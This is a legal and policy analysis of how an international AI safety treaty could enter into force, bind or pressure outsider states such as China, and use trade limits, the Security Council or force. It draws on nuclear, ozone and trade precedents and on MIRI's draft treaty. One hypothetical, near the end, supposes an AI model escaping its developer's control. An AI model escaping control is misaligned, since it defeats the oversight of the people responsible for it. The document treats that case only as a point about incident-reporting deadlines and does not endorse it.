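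The third method is to name the states that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 disarmament talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force. Of the 44, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

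The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only after every state on a fixed list ratifies it. India objected to being listed during the negotiations and declared that it would not sign. Although the list did not oblige India to join, it meant that the treaty could not take effect for any other state until India ratified it. The list also included Bangladesh, Colombia and Indonesia, none of which was likely to test a bomb. An AI treaty could instead list only the states whose absence would defeat its purpose.

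The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, offers a way to keep one state from blocking an agreement for all the others. Its conditions for entry into force included ratification by every state in the region, but any state could waive the conditions for itself. Enough states did so for the treaty to take effect among them by 1969. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver, and the treaty did not bind them until 1994.

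### Two models of who will join

Economists have studied why states stay out of agreements that would benefit them all. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked how large a coalition can become if no authority can force states to stay in it. A simple version has ten identical states. When a state restrains itself, it loses 7 units, and every state, including itself, gains 2.

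A state that restrains itself alone gives up 7 and gets 2 back, a net loss of 5, so no state will do it. If all ten restrain themselves, each gives up 7 and gets 20, a net gain of 13. When *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gains 2*k* − 7, and each of the others gains 2*k* without giving up anything.

| States that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
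| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 13 | no outsiders |

The members of a coalition decide together whether restraint is still worth it for them. A coalition of four is stable because any member that left would be worse off. The remaining three would each get −1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by staying.

A coalition of five does not hold. If one member leaves, the remaining four still get 1 each and keep cooperating. The state that left gets 8 without contributing, compared with 3 as a member, so it leaves. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fifth member of a coalition of four. The ten states get a total of 52, with 4 going to the members and 48 to the outsiders, whereas full cooperation would have given them 130.

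A minimum participation clause can remove the incentive to stay out of the treaty, but not the incentive to leave once it is in force. If the treaty binds nobody until all ten states have ratified, the tenth gets 13 by ratifying and 0 by staying out, because the others are not yet bound. Once in force, the treaty by default survives a departure, and a state that leaves while the other nine continue gets 18. The drafters could write that all duties lapse if anyone leaves, but the remaining nine would each get 11 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so they would have good reason to agree to continue. A state that expected this would still leave.

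Barrett concluded that an agreement of this kind can attract many states only when full cooperation would achieve little more than states would achieve by acting alone. Real treaties with nearly universal membership tend either to require little of each member or to use measures that this simple model leaves out, such as trade restrictions on outsiders. The states in the model are also identical, unlike AI powers.

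In the second model, three AI powers consider a cap on training runs, and none of them can benefit from free-riding. Each loses 7 by complying and gains 12 only if all three comply, because one developer outside the cap can undo it. If all three are bound, each ends up with 5. If only one or two are bound, each of those loses 7 and the others get 0.

In this case, a state whose two rivals are already bound gets 5 by joining and 0 by refusing, so it does better to join. But no state wants to be bound first, because the first to join gets 5 if both others follow and −7 if either does not. To go first, a state must believe the chance that both will follow is greater than 7 in 12, or about 58%. If it thinks the others will decide independently, it must be about 76% sure of each. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to be that sure of each other.

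A named-state clause removes the fear of ratifying early, because each of the three states owes nothing until the other two have also ratified, so the worst result is roughly 0 instead of −7. Two states can achieve much the same by depositing their ratifications together, as China and the United States did when they joined the Paris Agreement.

The clause also gives each of the three a veto. Once two have ratified, the third knows that its ratification is worth 5 to each of them. It could demand a concession worth 4 from each, such as looser export controls on chips, and they would still be better off agreeing than letting the treaty fail. Russia was in that position with the Kyoto Protocol in 2004. If the third state comes to think that the cap would impose a burden of 13 on it, it will not ratify, even though the other two still want the treaty.

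The second model also assumes that no state would rather win the race alone. Suppose a state would gain 9 by building an advanced model while its two rivals were under the cap. It would still ratify, because otherwise the cap would bind nobody. It would then cheat or leave, since 9 is more than 5. A minimum participation clause can't prevent this. The other two states would need a way to detect the breach and respond before the state benefited from it.

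The right clause therefore depends on the duty. Incident reports are useful to a small group, so a reporting duty can start after a few ratifications. A cap should wait for the states that could undo it. A single treaty can do both:

> Articles 3 to 6, on incident reports, enter into force thirty days after the fifth ratification. Article 7, on training runs, enters into force thirty days after China and the United States have both ratified. If this has not happened within three years of the opening for signature, any states that have ratified may agree to apply Article 7 among themselves.

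The last sentence works like the waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco. States that think a partial cap is useless can choose not to invoke it.

### Before the treaty is in force

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The article doesn't say how many years that allows, so it is debatable whether the states that ratified the nuclear test ban in the 1990s still owe this duty. A drafter who wants certainty should include a date on which the duty ends.

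The obligation in Article 18 had a practical effect in *Opel Austria* (1997), when an EU court annulled a customs duty on gearboxes from a General Motors plant in Austria. The European Community had imposed the duty in late December 1993, after completing its ratification of the agreement on the European Economic Area. That agreement was to take effect on 1 January 1994 and would prohibit customs duties between the Community and Austria. The court treated the rule in Article 18 as part of customary international law, so the rule bound the Community even though only states can join the law-of-treaties convention. The same reasoning would cover the EU's current position under the AI convention.

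The AI convention's purpose is so broad that a signatory would have to do something extreme to defeat it. The purpose of a treaty capping training runs would be easier to defeat. If a signatory rushed to finish a run far above the cap before the treaty took effect, the model would still exist afterwards, and the others could reasonably say that the treaty had lost much of its point. The signatory would answer that it had continued a lawful programme. The drafters can prevent this dispute with a standstill clause, under which each state promises from the day of signature not to start a run above the cap.

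A state can easily end the interim duty. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court under President Clinton on 31 December 2000. In May 2002 the Bush administration ended the duty, with no notice period, by sending a short letter to the UN Secretary-General, the depositary. The letter said that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had no legal obligations from its signature.

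A vote against ratification does not necessarily end a signatory's limited duty under a treaty, because other states must be able to tell what the government intends. After the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, the Clinton administration told other governments that the United States would continue to act as a signatory. For the AI convention, the Dutch government's Treaty Database has no log entry for the United States between March 2025 and June 2026. The United States apparently still has the duty of a signatory, which it could end with one letter to the Council of Europe.

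States that want a treaty's duties to start before it enters into force need provisional application, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, never entered into force. States applied it provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and they accepted many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed.

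Provisional application can be quick. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, and said it would apply the convention at once instead of waiting the usual thirty days. International inspectors were in the country by 1 October. Governments could use the same method after a serious AI accident if a treaty text and a team of inspectors were ready.

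A treaty can bind a state that applies it only provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it, and in 2009 gave notice that it would not become a party. In 2014 arbitrators held that the treaty had protected investors in Russia while it applied provisionally, and ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion. Russia fought the awards in the Dutch courts for years. A government that remembers this case will ask for a narrow clause on provisional application. A US president will probably also want to limit the clause to duties the executive can carry out under existing law.

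Provisional application suits incident reporting better than a cap on developers. A state that shares reports provisionally can stop if its rivals never ratify, and it will have lost little. But a provisional cap would bind it before its rivals, which is what the three AI powers feared.

Signatories can also build institutions before an agreement takes effect. The signatories of the test ban treaty set up a preparatory commission in 1996, and its monitoring stations have detected North Korea's nuclear tests even though the treaty is not in force. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until all 44 required states have ratified it.

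The Council of Europe's AI convention has no clause on provisional application, but its signatories could still agree separately to apply it provisionally. The Council's members have done this before, when one state's failure to ratify was holding up a treaty. Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights was meant to speed up an overloaded court, partly by letting a single judge reject plainly inadmissible complaints. It needed ratification by all 47 members at the time, and from late 2006 only Russia's was missing. In May 2009 the members agreed in Madrid that any state could provisionally accept the new procedures for complaints against itself. Russia ratified the protocol the following February, and it entered into force in June 2010. The 21 signatories of the AI convention could likewise agree to start exchanging information about AI risks provisionally, without waiting for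 four more ratifications.

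## Dealing with a key state that stays outside

Since 2023, governments have endorsed common texts on AI at two series of meetings: the general AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England, and the summits on responsible AI in the military domain. None of these texts is legally binding, so a state gives up little by endorsing one. Even so, the United States and China have backed the same text at only three of the seven meetings.

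| Meeting | Who endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
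| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 (military) | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

The United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris summit statement for different reasons. US Vice President J. D. Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, while the British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told that summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions were compatible because the declaration described voluntary initiatives and set up no governing body.

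China has said less about its absences. It sent delegates to both Seoul meetings. After the military summit, its foreign ministry said only that China would remain open and constructive.

The A Coruña text contained 20 principles, according to Asia Financial, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. France, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine signed it. The report gives no American or Chinese reason for refusing, but people at the summit offered several explanations for why so few countries signed. Some delegates said that uncertainty about US-European relations had made governments hesitate. Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments see the need for limits but do not want to accept limits that their adversaries escape. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process,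 said that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies than before, even in a non-binding text. If she is right, drafters who make a declaration more concrete, and so more useful, should expect fewer states to sign it.

The states that agree can proceed without the absent one, reward it for joining, restrict trade with it, ask the UN Security Council to bind it or, at the extreme, use force. International law allows them to proceed alone but forbids force in almost all cases.

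### Going ahead alone

Willing states can always bind themselves. But before they agree to cap training, they need to know how much time the cap would gain them until an outsider trained a dangerous model anyway.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how quickly developers outside a pause would catch up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans until people know how to control it. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused and nobody enforced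 the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Estimates from 2026 are close to their figure for China. In January the research organisation Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the same month that Chinese developers might be only months behind. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* described some recent Chinese models as performing on par with ChatGPT and Claude, but cited no test.

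With a gap of seven months, an American pause that China did not join would add about seven months to the time available for solving the safety problem. Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous capability in three years and Chinese developers seven months later. If the Americans stop and the Chinese keep their pace, the capability arrives in three years and seven months, and the Americans lose their lead. The delay would be longer if Chinese companies now depend on copying American advances, and shorter if American researchers and investors moved abroad. Estimates of the gap also compare released models, so they can miss a lead that a company keeps inside its laboratory.

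The figure for the rest of the world is less certain because it depends on who obtains enough chips. One candidate is the French developer Mistral. According to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, has invested €1.7 billion in Mistral, and the two are developing computing capacity in Europe to train AI models.

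A cap that neither leading country joins would not delay the frontier, because it would limit only companies that are already behind. Its members could still learn how to verify one another's data centres.

### Rewarding states that join

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals started in 1987 without China and India. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra costs of developing countries that gave up the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

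An AI agreement could offer states money, security or computing power to join. MIRI's draft would let parties keep making and using AI chips under supervision, which Scher and colleagues see as an incentive to join. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty with the same initial limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but its parties would work to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. A state could hope to benefit without joining, so the offer gives it little reason to accept the cap.

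Reserving benefits for an agreement's members is mostly lawful, because governments can choose whom they pay or allow to use their computers. But easier trade in goods, such as automatic export licences for chips, falls under the *most-favoured-nation* rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO member that gives one country a trade advantage must extend it to the same goods going to or coming from every other WTO member, unless an exception applies.

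Rewards work best on states that lack what the members can offer. A country without frontier developers may accept a cap in return for reliable access to models. The United States already has those models, and China would probably ask for an end to American chip controls, which Washington considers necessary for its security.

### Restricting trade with non-parties

States that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol also faced trade restrictions. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties by January 1990. Under the amended text, parties also had to stop exporting the first group of these chemicals to non-parties from January 1993. The parties listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and banned imports of them from non-parties. They considered extending the restrictions to goods made with the chemicals but no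 longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

An AI agreement would run into the same difficulty. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, and a government can ban companies from selling access to a model that a non-party developer trained above the cap. But they could hardly tell whether such a model had helped to write a piece of software.

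Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol includes an exception that drafters of an AI agreement should copy. The parties could exempt a non-party from the trade ban if their meeting found that it complied fully with the controls and it had submitted data to prove this. The exception helped governments that obeyed the rules but could not get their parliaments to ratify the protocol. Every state in the world eventually joined. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade ban did much to achieve this, although the fund and the arrival of affordable substitutes also helped.

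Trade law generally forbids WTO members to ban exports or to discriminate between other members. It allows exceptions for measures that protect human life or health, provided that a state does not apply them arbitrarily or unjustifiably. A lawyer from the WTO's predecessor advised the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol that the trade restrictions in Article 4 could fit such an exception, and no state ever challenged them in the WTO.

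The *Shrimp–Turtle* case shows what "arbitrary" can mean. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require their boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but found that the United States had applied it unjustifiably, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. The United States then opened negotiations with the complainants, made the rule more flexible, and won in 2001. An AI trade restriction is therefore easier to defend if the members have offered every affected state the same terms, and if a state can avoid the restriction either by joining the agreement or through its own conduct.

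Governments that restrict chips usually invoke another exception, which covers their essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review whether a state had met the conditions of this exception, but the United States maintains that each state judges that for itself. China filed a complaint about American chip controls in December 2022. The WTO's Appellate Body has had no members since 2020, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing it. Drafters still have good reasons under trade law to write a fair rule, although for now trade law would probably not stop an unfair one.

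MIRI's draft would restrict non-parties' access to much more than AI chips. Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It refers to Articles V and VII for the denial of access to non-parties, but those articles mainly cover how parties gather their own chips in declared facilities and check how they are used. Article VI restricts exports, with a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Parties would also need authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Factories have used that technology since about 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

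Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, which limits some of these provisions but not others. Parties can lawfully agree not to sell chips to an outsider because this restricts only themselves, though trade law still applies. They cannot take away an outsider's right to own the chips it already has or makes itself. A non-party with its own chip factories, such as China if it stayed outside, would break no treaty by running them or by continuing to train models on the chips they produce. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that produces notable AI chips.

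Their draft would let companies in non-party countries rent chips remotely, under supervision, from data centres in party countries. They suggest that parties could later forbid this too, or cut non-parties off from AI models altogether.

Taiwan needs its own solution because Beijing's claim to the island makes it very hard for Taiwan to join a treaty between states, yet its company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement, but it should also state that a territory under inspection counts as a party for trade. Otherwise the presumption of denial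 in Article VI could cut TSMC off from the equipment it needs to make chips.

### A supply-chain coalition without China

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Reports differ on the number of signatories. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, counted nine, including the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted the declaration with the State Department's summary, which lists ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

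*US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) also counted ten signatories and reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were likely to sign a week later. On 25 November, however, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine others.

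The signatories belong to Pax Silica, an initiative that the United States launched in December 2025 to strengthen the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. In the declaration, they say they want to protect sensitive technology that could give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage, as well as critical infrastructure, including ports, power supplies and communications networks. They call protecting both "a shared endeavor" and provide for working groups. The State Department proposed five subjects for these groups, from the adoption of AI in key industries to its security and resilience. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the following six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

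The declaration does not meet the tests for a binding agreement, so it is a political commitment. The signatories "declare" a common understanding, and the text sets no deadlines or specific duties. It bans no trade and does not mention China, though American officials often use its phrase "non-market policies and practices" for Chinese industrial policy. Mint reports that the signatories agreed to draw up a joint list of technologies that need more protection from Chinese influence. The declaration contains no such plan, so the working groups would have to produce the list. Each government would then have to put the list into its own export law, because the declaration refers only to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies".

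The declaration also does little for AI safety because it sets no limit on training and does not require model tests or incident reports. But the governments behind it host companies that supply much of what an AI developer needs, including American chip designers, South Korean memory makers and Japanese equipment makers. If these governments later agreed on safety rules, they could restrict exports to states that rejected the rules.

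Even if the coalition leaves out its rival, its trade rule would also depend on the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The coalition may not get Dutch support. In December 2026, the Dutch and French governments were resisting American pressure over export limits, and IO+ reported that they strongly opposed the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would further restrict sales and servicing of ASML's older machines for Chinese customers.

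VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing closed, exclusive groupings in AI. The State Department had said when it launched Pax Silica that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. The Shenzhen meeting still went ahead, and the two governments continued to discuss AI risks. However, VOA noted that the incident mechanism they had discussed in September was not yet working, and that communication so far had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Coalition members who want China's incident reports would do well to keep the reporting channel separate from the supply-chain groups, so that China can join it without appearing to submit to those groups.

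### Binding an outsider through the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose duties on a state that has not joined a particular treaty, because every UN member agreed in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. This is largely consistent with the third-state rule, since the state gave its consent when it joined the UN.

The UN Security Council can order economic sanctions or authorise force only after it finds a threat to international peace. It has also made general rules, such as Resolution 1540 of 2004, which required all states to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to license large data centres or to report serious AI incidents. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, this duty would prevail over any conflicting treaty, including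 a trade agreement.

A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement, can therefore block any resolution against themselves. Both would have to support or at least tolerate a resolution against anyone else. Both did so in 2006, when the Council unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test. But support can fade, as it did in March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. The sanctions themselves stayed in force.

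The Security Council is therefore most useful when the United States and China have already agreed and want to bring in a third country. Miotti gives it an early role, with parties reporting to the Council any person or group they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI. MIRI's draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps that parties should normally take before acting on their own.

### Using force against an outsider

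Article XII of MIRI's draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor, whether a party or not, is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to start. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the party should try measures such as sanctions first. The party must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government.

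Scher and colleagues assume that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. In a footnote, they compare the danger of a non-signatory building one to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. They note that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb, and that an AI agreement could not tolerate even one such failure. They accept that similar agreements usually leave the possibility of force unstated, but they prefer to state it because clear consequences deter better and because a written rule can also limit attacks that states might make anyway.

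The rule has a low threshold. Under Article II, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits is aimed at superintelligence. The limit for a new training run is 10²⁴ FLOP. By the draft's figures, sixteen of Nvidia's standard H100 AI chips would take two years to reach it, so a thousand would take about twelve days. At mid-2025 prices, a thousand chips cost roughly $31 million. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used three times the permitted computation. A university consortium in a non-party state could exceed the limit with a model less powerful than many already in use.

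Article XII also refers to activities "in violation of" the draft's other articles, which do not bind a non-party. The parties could still call a non-party's conduct dangerous, but any right to attack that state would have to come from outside their own treaty.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Charter makes exceptions for action authorised by the Security Council and for self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on Article 51 and adds that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

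Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before it is attacked. In the *Caroline* affair, a dispute over a British raid on an American steamer in 1837, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Others reject any right to act first, since Article 51 of the UN Charter does not mention threatened attacks. In 2004 an expert panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack. It said that states with good evidence of a more distant threat should take their case to the Security Council.

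The best argument for Article XII is that this idea of imminence does not suit superintelligence. Defenders can still stop an army at the border after it moves, but if a finished AI system could defeat every defence, the last chance to act would come during training or earlier. Some governments have argued that the test for nuclear weapons and terrorism should similarly be whether a state would get another chance to prevent the attack.

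The argument has a weakness that better evidence about AI would not remove. The right of self-defence covers attacks, but the disaster that Scher and colleagues fear most is an accident, in which a developer loses control of a system it never meant to use against anyone. The Soviet Union harmed its neighbours at Chernobyl, yet few would argue that those neighbours had a right to bomb its reactors beforehand. The International Court of Justice also read the right narrowly in *Armed Activities* (2005), a case between Congo and Uganda, when it held that Article 51 does not allow force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the limits the article sets.

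States have bombed nuclear facilities to prevent a future weapon, and international reactions have varied. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, few governments protested. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes show that states sometimes use force this way, but they are weak evidence that the law permits it, because many governments called them illegal and the United States could veto any Security Council condemnation.

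Even the written threat in Article XII may be unlawful. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that declaring readiness to use force is an illegal threat if using that force would be illegal. Article XII is meant to deter outsiders, which works only if they believe the parties are ready to strike.

Under Article XII, the parties agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as an act of aggression and not to retaliate. A state can consent in advance to some foreign intervention. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide. But a state outside the agreement has given no such consent, so if the parties bombed its data centre without a valid claim of self-defence, it could defend itself and ask its allies for help.

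Article XII could also endanger the rest of the treaty. Under Article 53 of the law-of-treaties convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a *peremptory norm*, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as one. Article 44 does not allow a court to remove only the offending clause, so the caps and inspections would be void too. Scher and colleagues could answer that their clause applies the UN Charter because it refers to Article 51. That reading would save the treaty, but Article XII would then allow no more force than the Charter already does.

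Measures short of a military strike have legal limits too. States can impose visa bans without a treaty, since no state has a general right to have its citizens admitted elsewhere. Cyber sabotage is harder to justify. If it destroys equipment, many lawyers would treat it like a physical attack, and less damaging operations can still violate the other state's sovereignty. Seizing chips at sea normally requires the consent of the state whose flag the ship flies.

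In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, and handed it over to the US Navy. The US government let the ship go because no rule of international law prohibited Yemen from buying the missiles. The same problem would arise if one non-party shipped AI chips to another.

The discussion so far concerns outsiders weaker than the coalition. Scher and colleagues say no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China. MIRI's draft makes these two states the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus. If either stayed out, or left under the draft's withdrawal article, Protective Actions against it would mean attacking a nuclear power.

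A drafter could keep much of the deterrence without the legal risk. The treaty could require parties to share evidence of a dangerous project at once, hold an emergency meeting within 48 hours, cut off chip exports and cloud access to the actor involved, and take the case to the Security Council together. It could also state that it neither widens nor narrows the right of self-defence, and that a party invoking that right must report to the Council immediately, as Article 51 requires. MIRI's Article XII requires a public statement but not a report to the Council.

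## Limiting an agreement in scope or in time

A key state that refuses a full AI treaty may still accept one that covers fewer subjects or ends on a fixed date. The United States and China have cooperated on science under an agreement of limited duration since 1979. The agreement has expired at least three times since 2017, and both countries say the current version leaves out AI.

### The US–China science agreement

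President Jimmy Carter and China's leader Deng Xiaoping signed the U.S.-China science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. According to the text in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979), it took effect on signature and would last five years unless both governments agreed to extend it. It named fields such as agriculture, energy, space and health, and let the governments add others. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) notes that it did not need the Senate's consent.

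The agreement sets common rules for the accords that government agencies conclude under it, but does not oblige either government to run any particular project. The Congressional Research Service estimates that there are about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear safety. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits this cooperation with better seasonal flu vaccines and a study that helped prevent millions of birth defects. Critics think China gained more than the United States. In 2017, US patent officials identified over 400 Chinese patents tied to joint projects that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States.

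When the agreement came up for renewal in August 2023, Republican members of Congress asked the Biden administration not to renew it, citing joint farm research that used drone images and could also have military uses. The State Department sought only a six-month extension, to keep the agreement in force while it obtained authority to negotiate stronger terms, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *US seeks to extend China science accord but only briefly for now* (2023). The two governments agreed on another six months in February 2024 but missed the next deadline, and the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024.

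On 13 December 2024, five weeks before President Trump took office, the United States and China signed a protocol in Beijing that amended their science and technology agreement and extended it for five years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) reports that the extension took effect from 27 August 2024, 108 days before the signing.

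### What covered the 108 days

Experts disagreed at the time about what the lapse meant. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Chemistry World that without an agreement, all the activities under it "must come to a halt". Caroline Wagner, a science policy researcher at Ohio State University, said in U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *A Victim of Geopolitical Tensions* that the agreement had "only lapsed, not expired" and that its core remained in place.

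Neither answer fits every project, because the agencies' accords depended on the main agreement in different ways. Article 11 of the 1979 text provides that the end of the agreement does not affect the validity or duration of the accords made under it. If later amendments did not change that clause, an accord with its own end date continued through the autumn of 2024. But some accords end when the main agreement ends. The governments had dealt with these after an earlier lapse, in a protocol reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018). The protocol recorded that the agreement had terminated on 26 October 2017, and extended both the agreement and the accords that shared its term for six months from the following day. The governments signed it in the last days of January 2018, so those accords had no basis in force for about three months.

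Most university research did not need the agreement. Wagner noted that most American scientists who work with foreign colleagues never refer to such an agreement. Government agencies could also continue whatever their domestic law allowed, but without the agreement's rules on matters such as access to research sites.

Backdating can fix part of this problem. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not apply to earlier acts or events unless the parties intended otherwise. The International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), so it also governs an agreement with the United States. Washington and Beijing showed that they intended otherwise by choosing 27 August as the effective date. The agreement's rules on intellectual property could therefore cover a joint discovery made by two government laboratories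 in October 2024, even though no such rules were in force that month.

But backdating cannot recover missed opportunities. If an agency cancelled a field trip in September because its lawyers saw no legal basis for it, the December protocol could not restore the missing measurements. Nor could it have reassured anyone during the gap, when nobody knew whether the governments would sign anything.

A duty with a deadline is even harder to backdate. Suppose a treaty requires states to report AI incidents within 72 hours, it lapses on the same dates, and a model escapes in one state on 1 October. If the parties renew the treaty ten weeks after the reporting deadline and apply it from August, that state is late as soon as it signs, although it had no duty to report at the time. The drafters could instead require each party to report incidents that occurred during the gap within thirty days of the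 renewal.

### Whether it covers joint AI safety testing

The new protocol is much narrower than the old agreement. State Department officials said that it covers basic research in fields such as weather, oceanography and geology, according to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*. They also said it excludes "critical or emerging technologies". Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* lists AI-related technologies among these. Lan (2024) interpreted the protocol the same way in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review.

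A lawyer could still argue that the agreement covers safety testing. McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, reports that the exclusion covers work related to *developing* such technologies, and testing whether a model can help to build a weapon does not develop the model. Some of the agencies' accords also cover standards and measurement, and the US government's AI testing centre is part of its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

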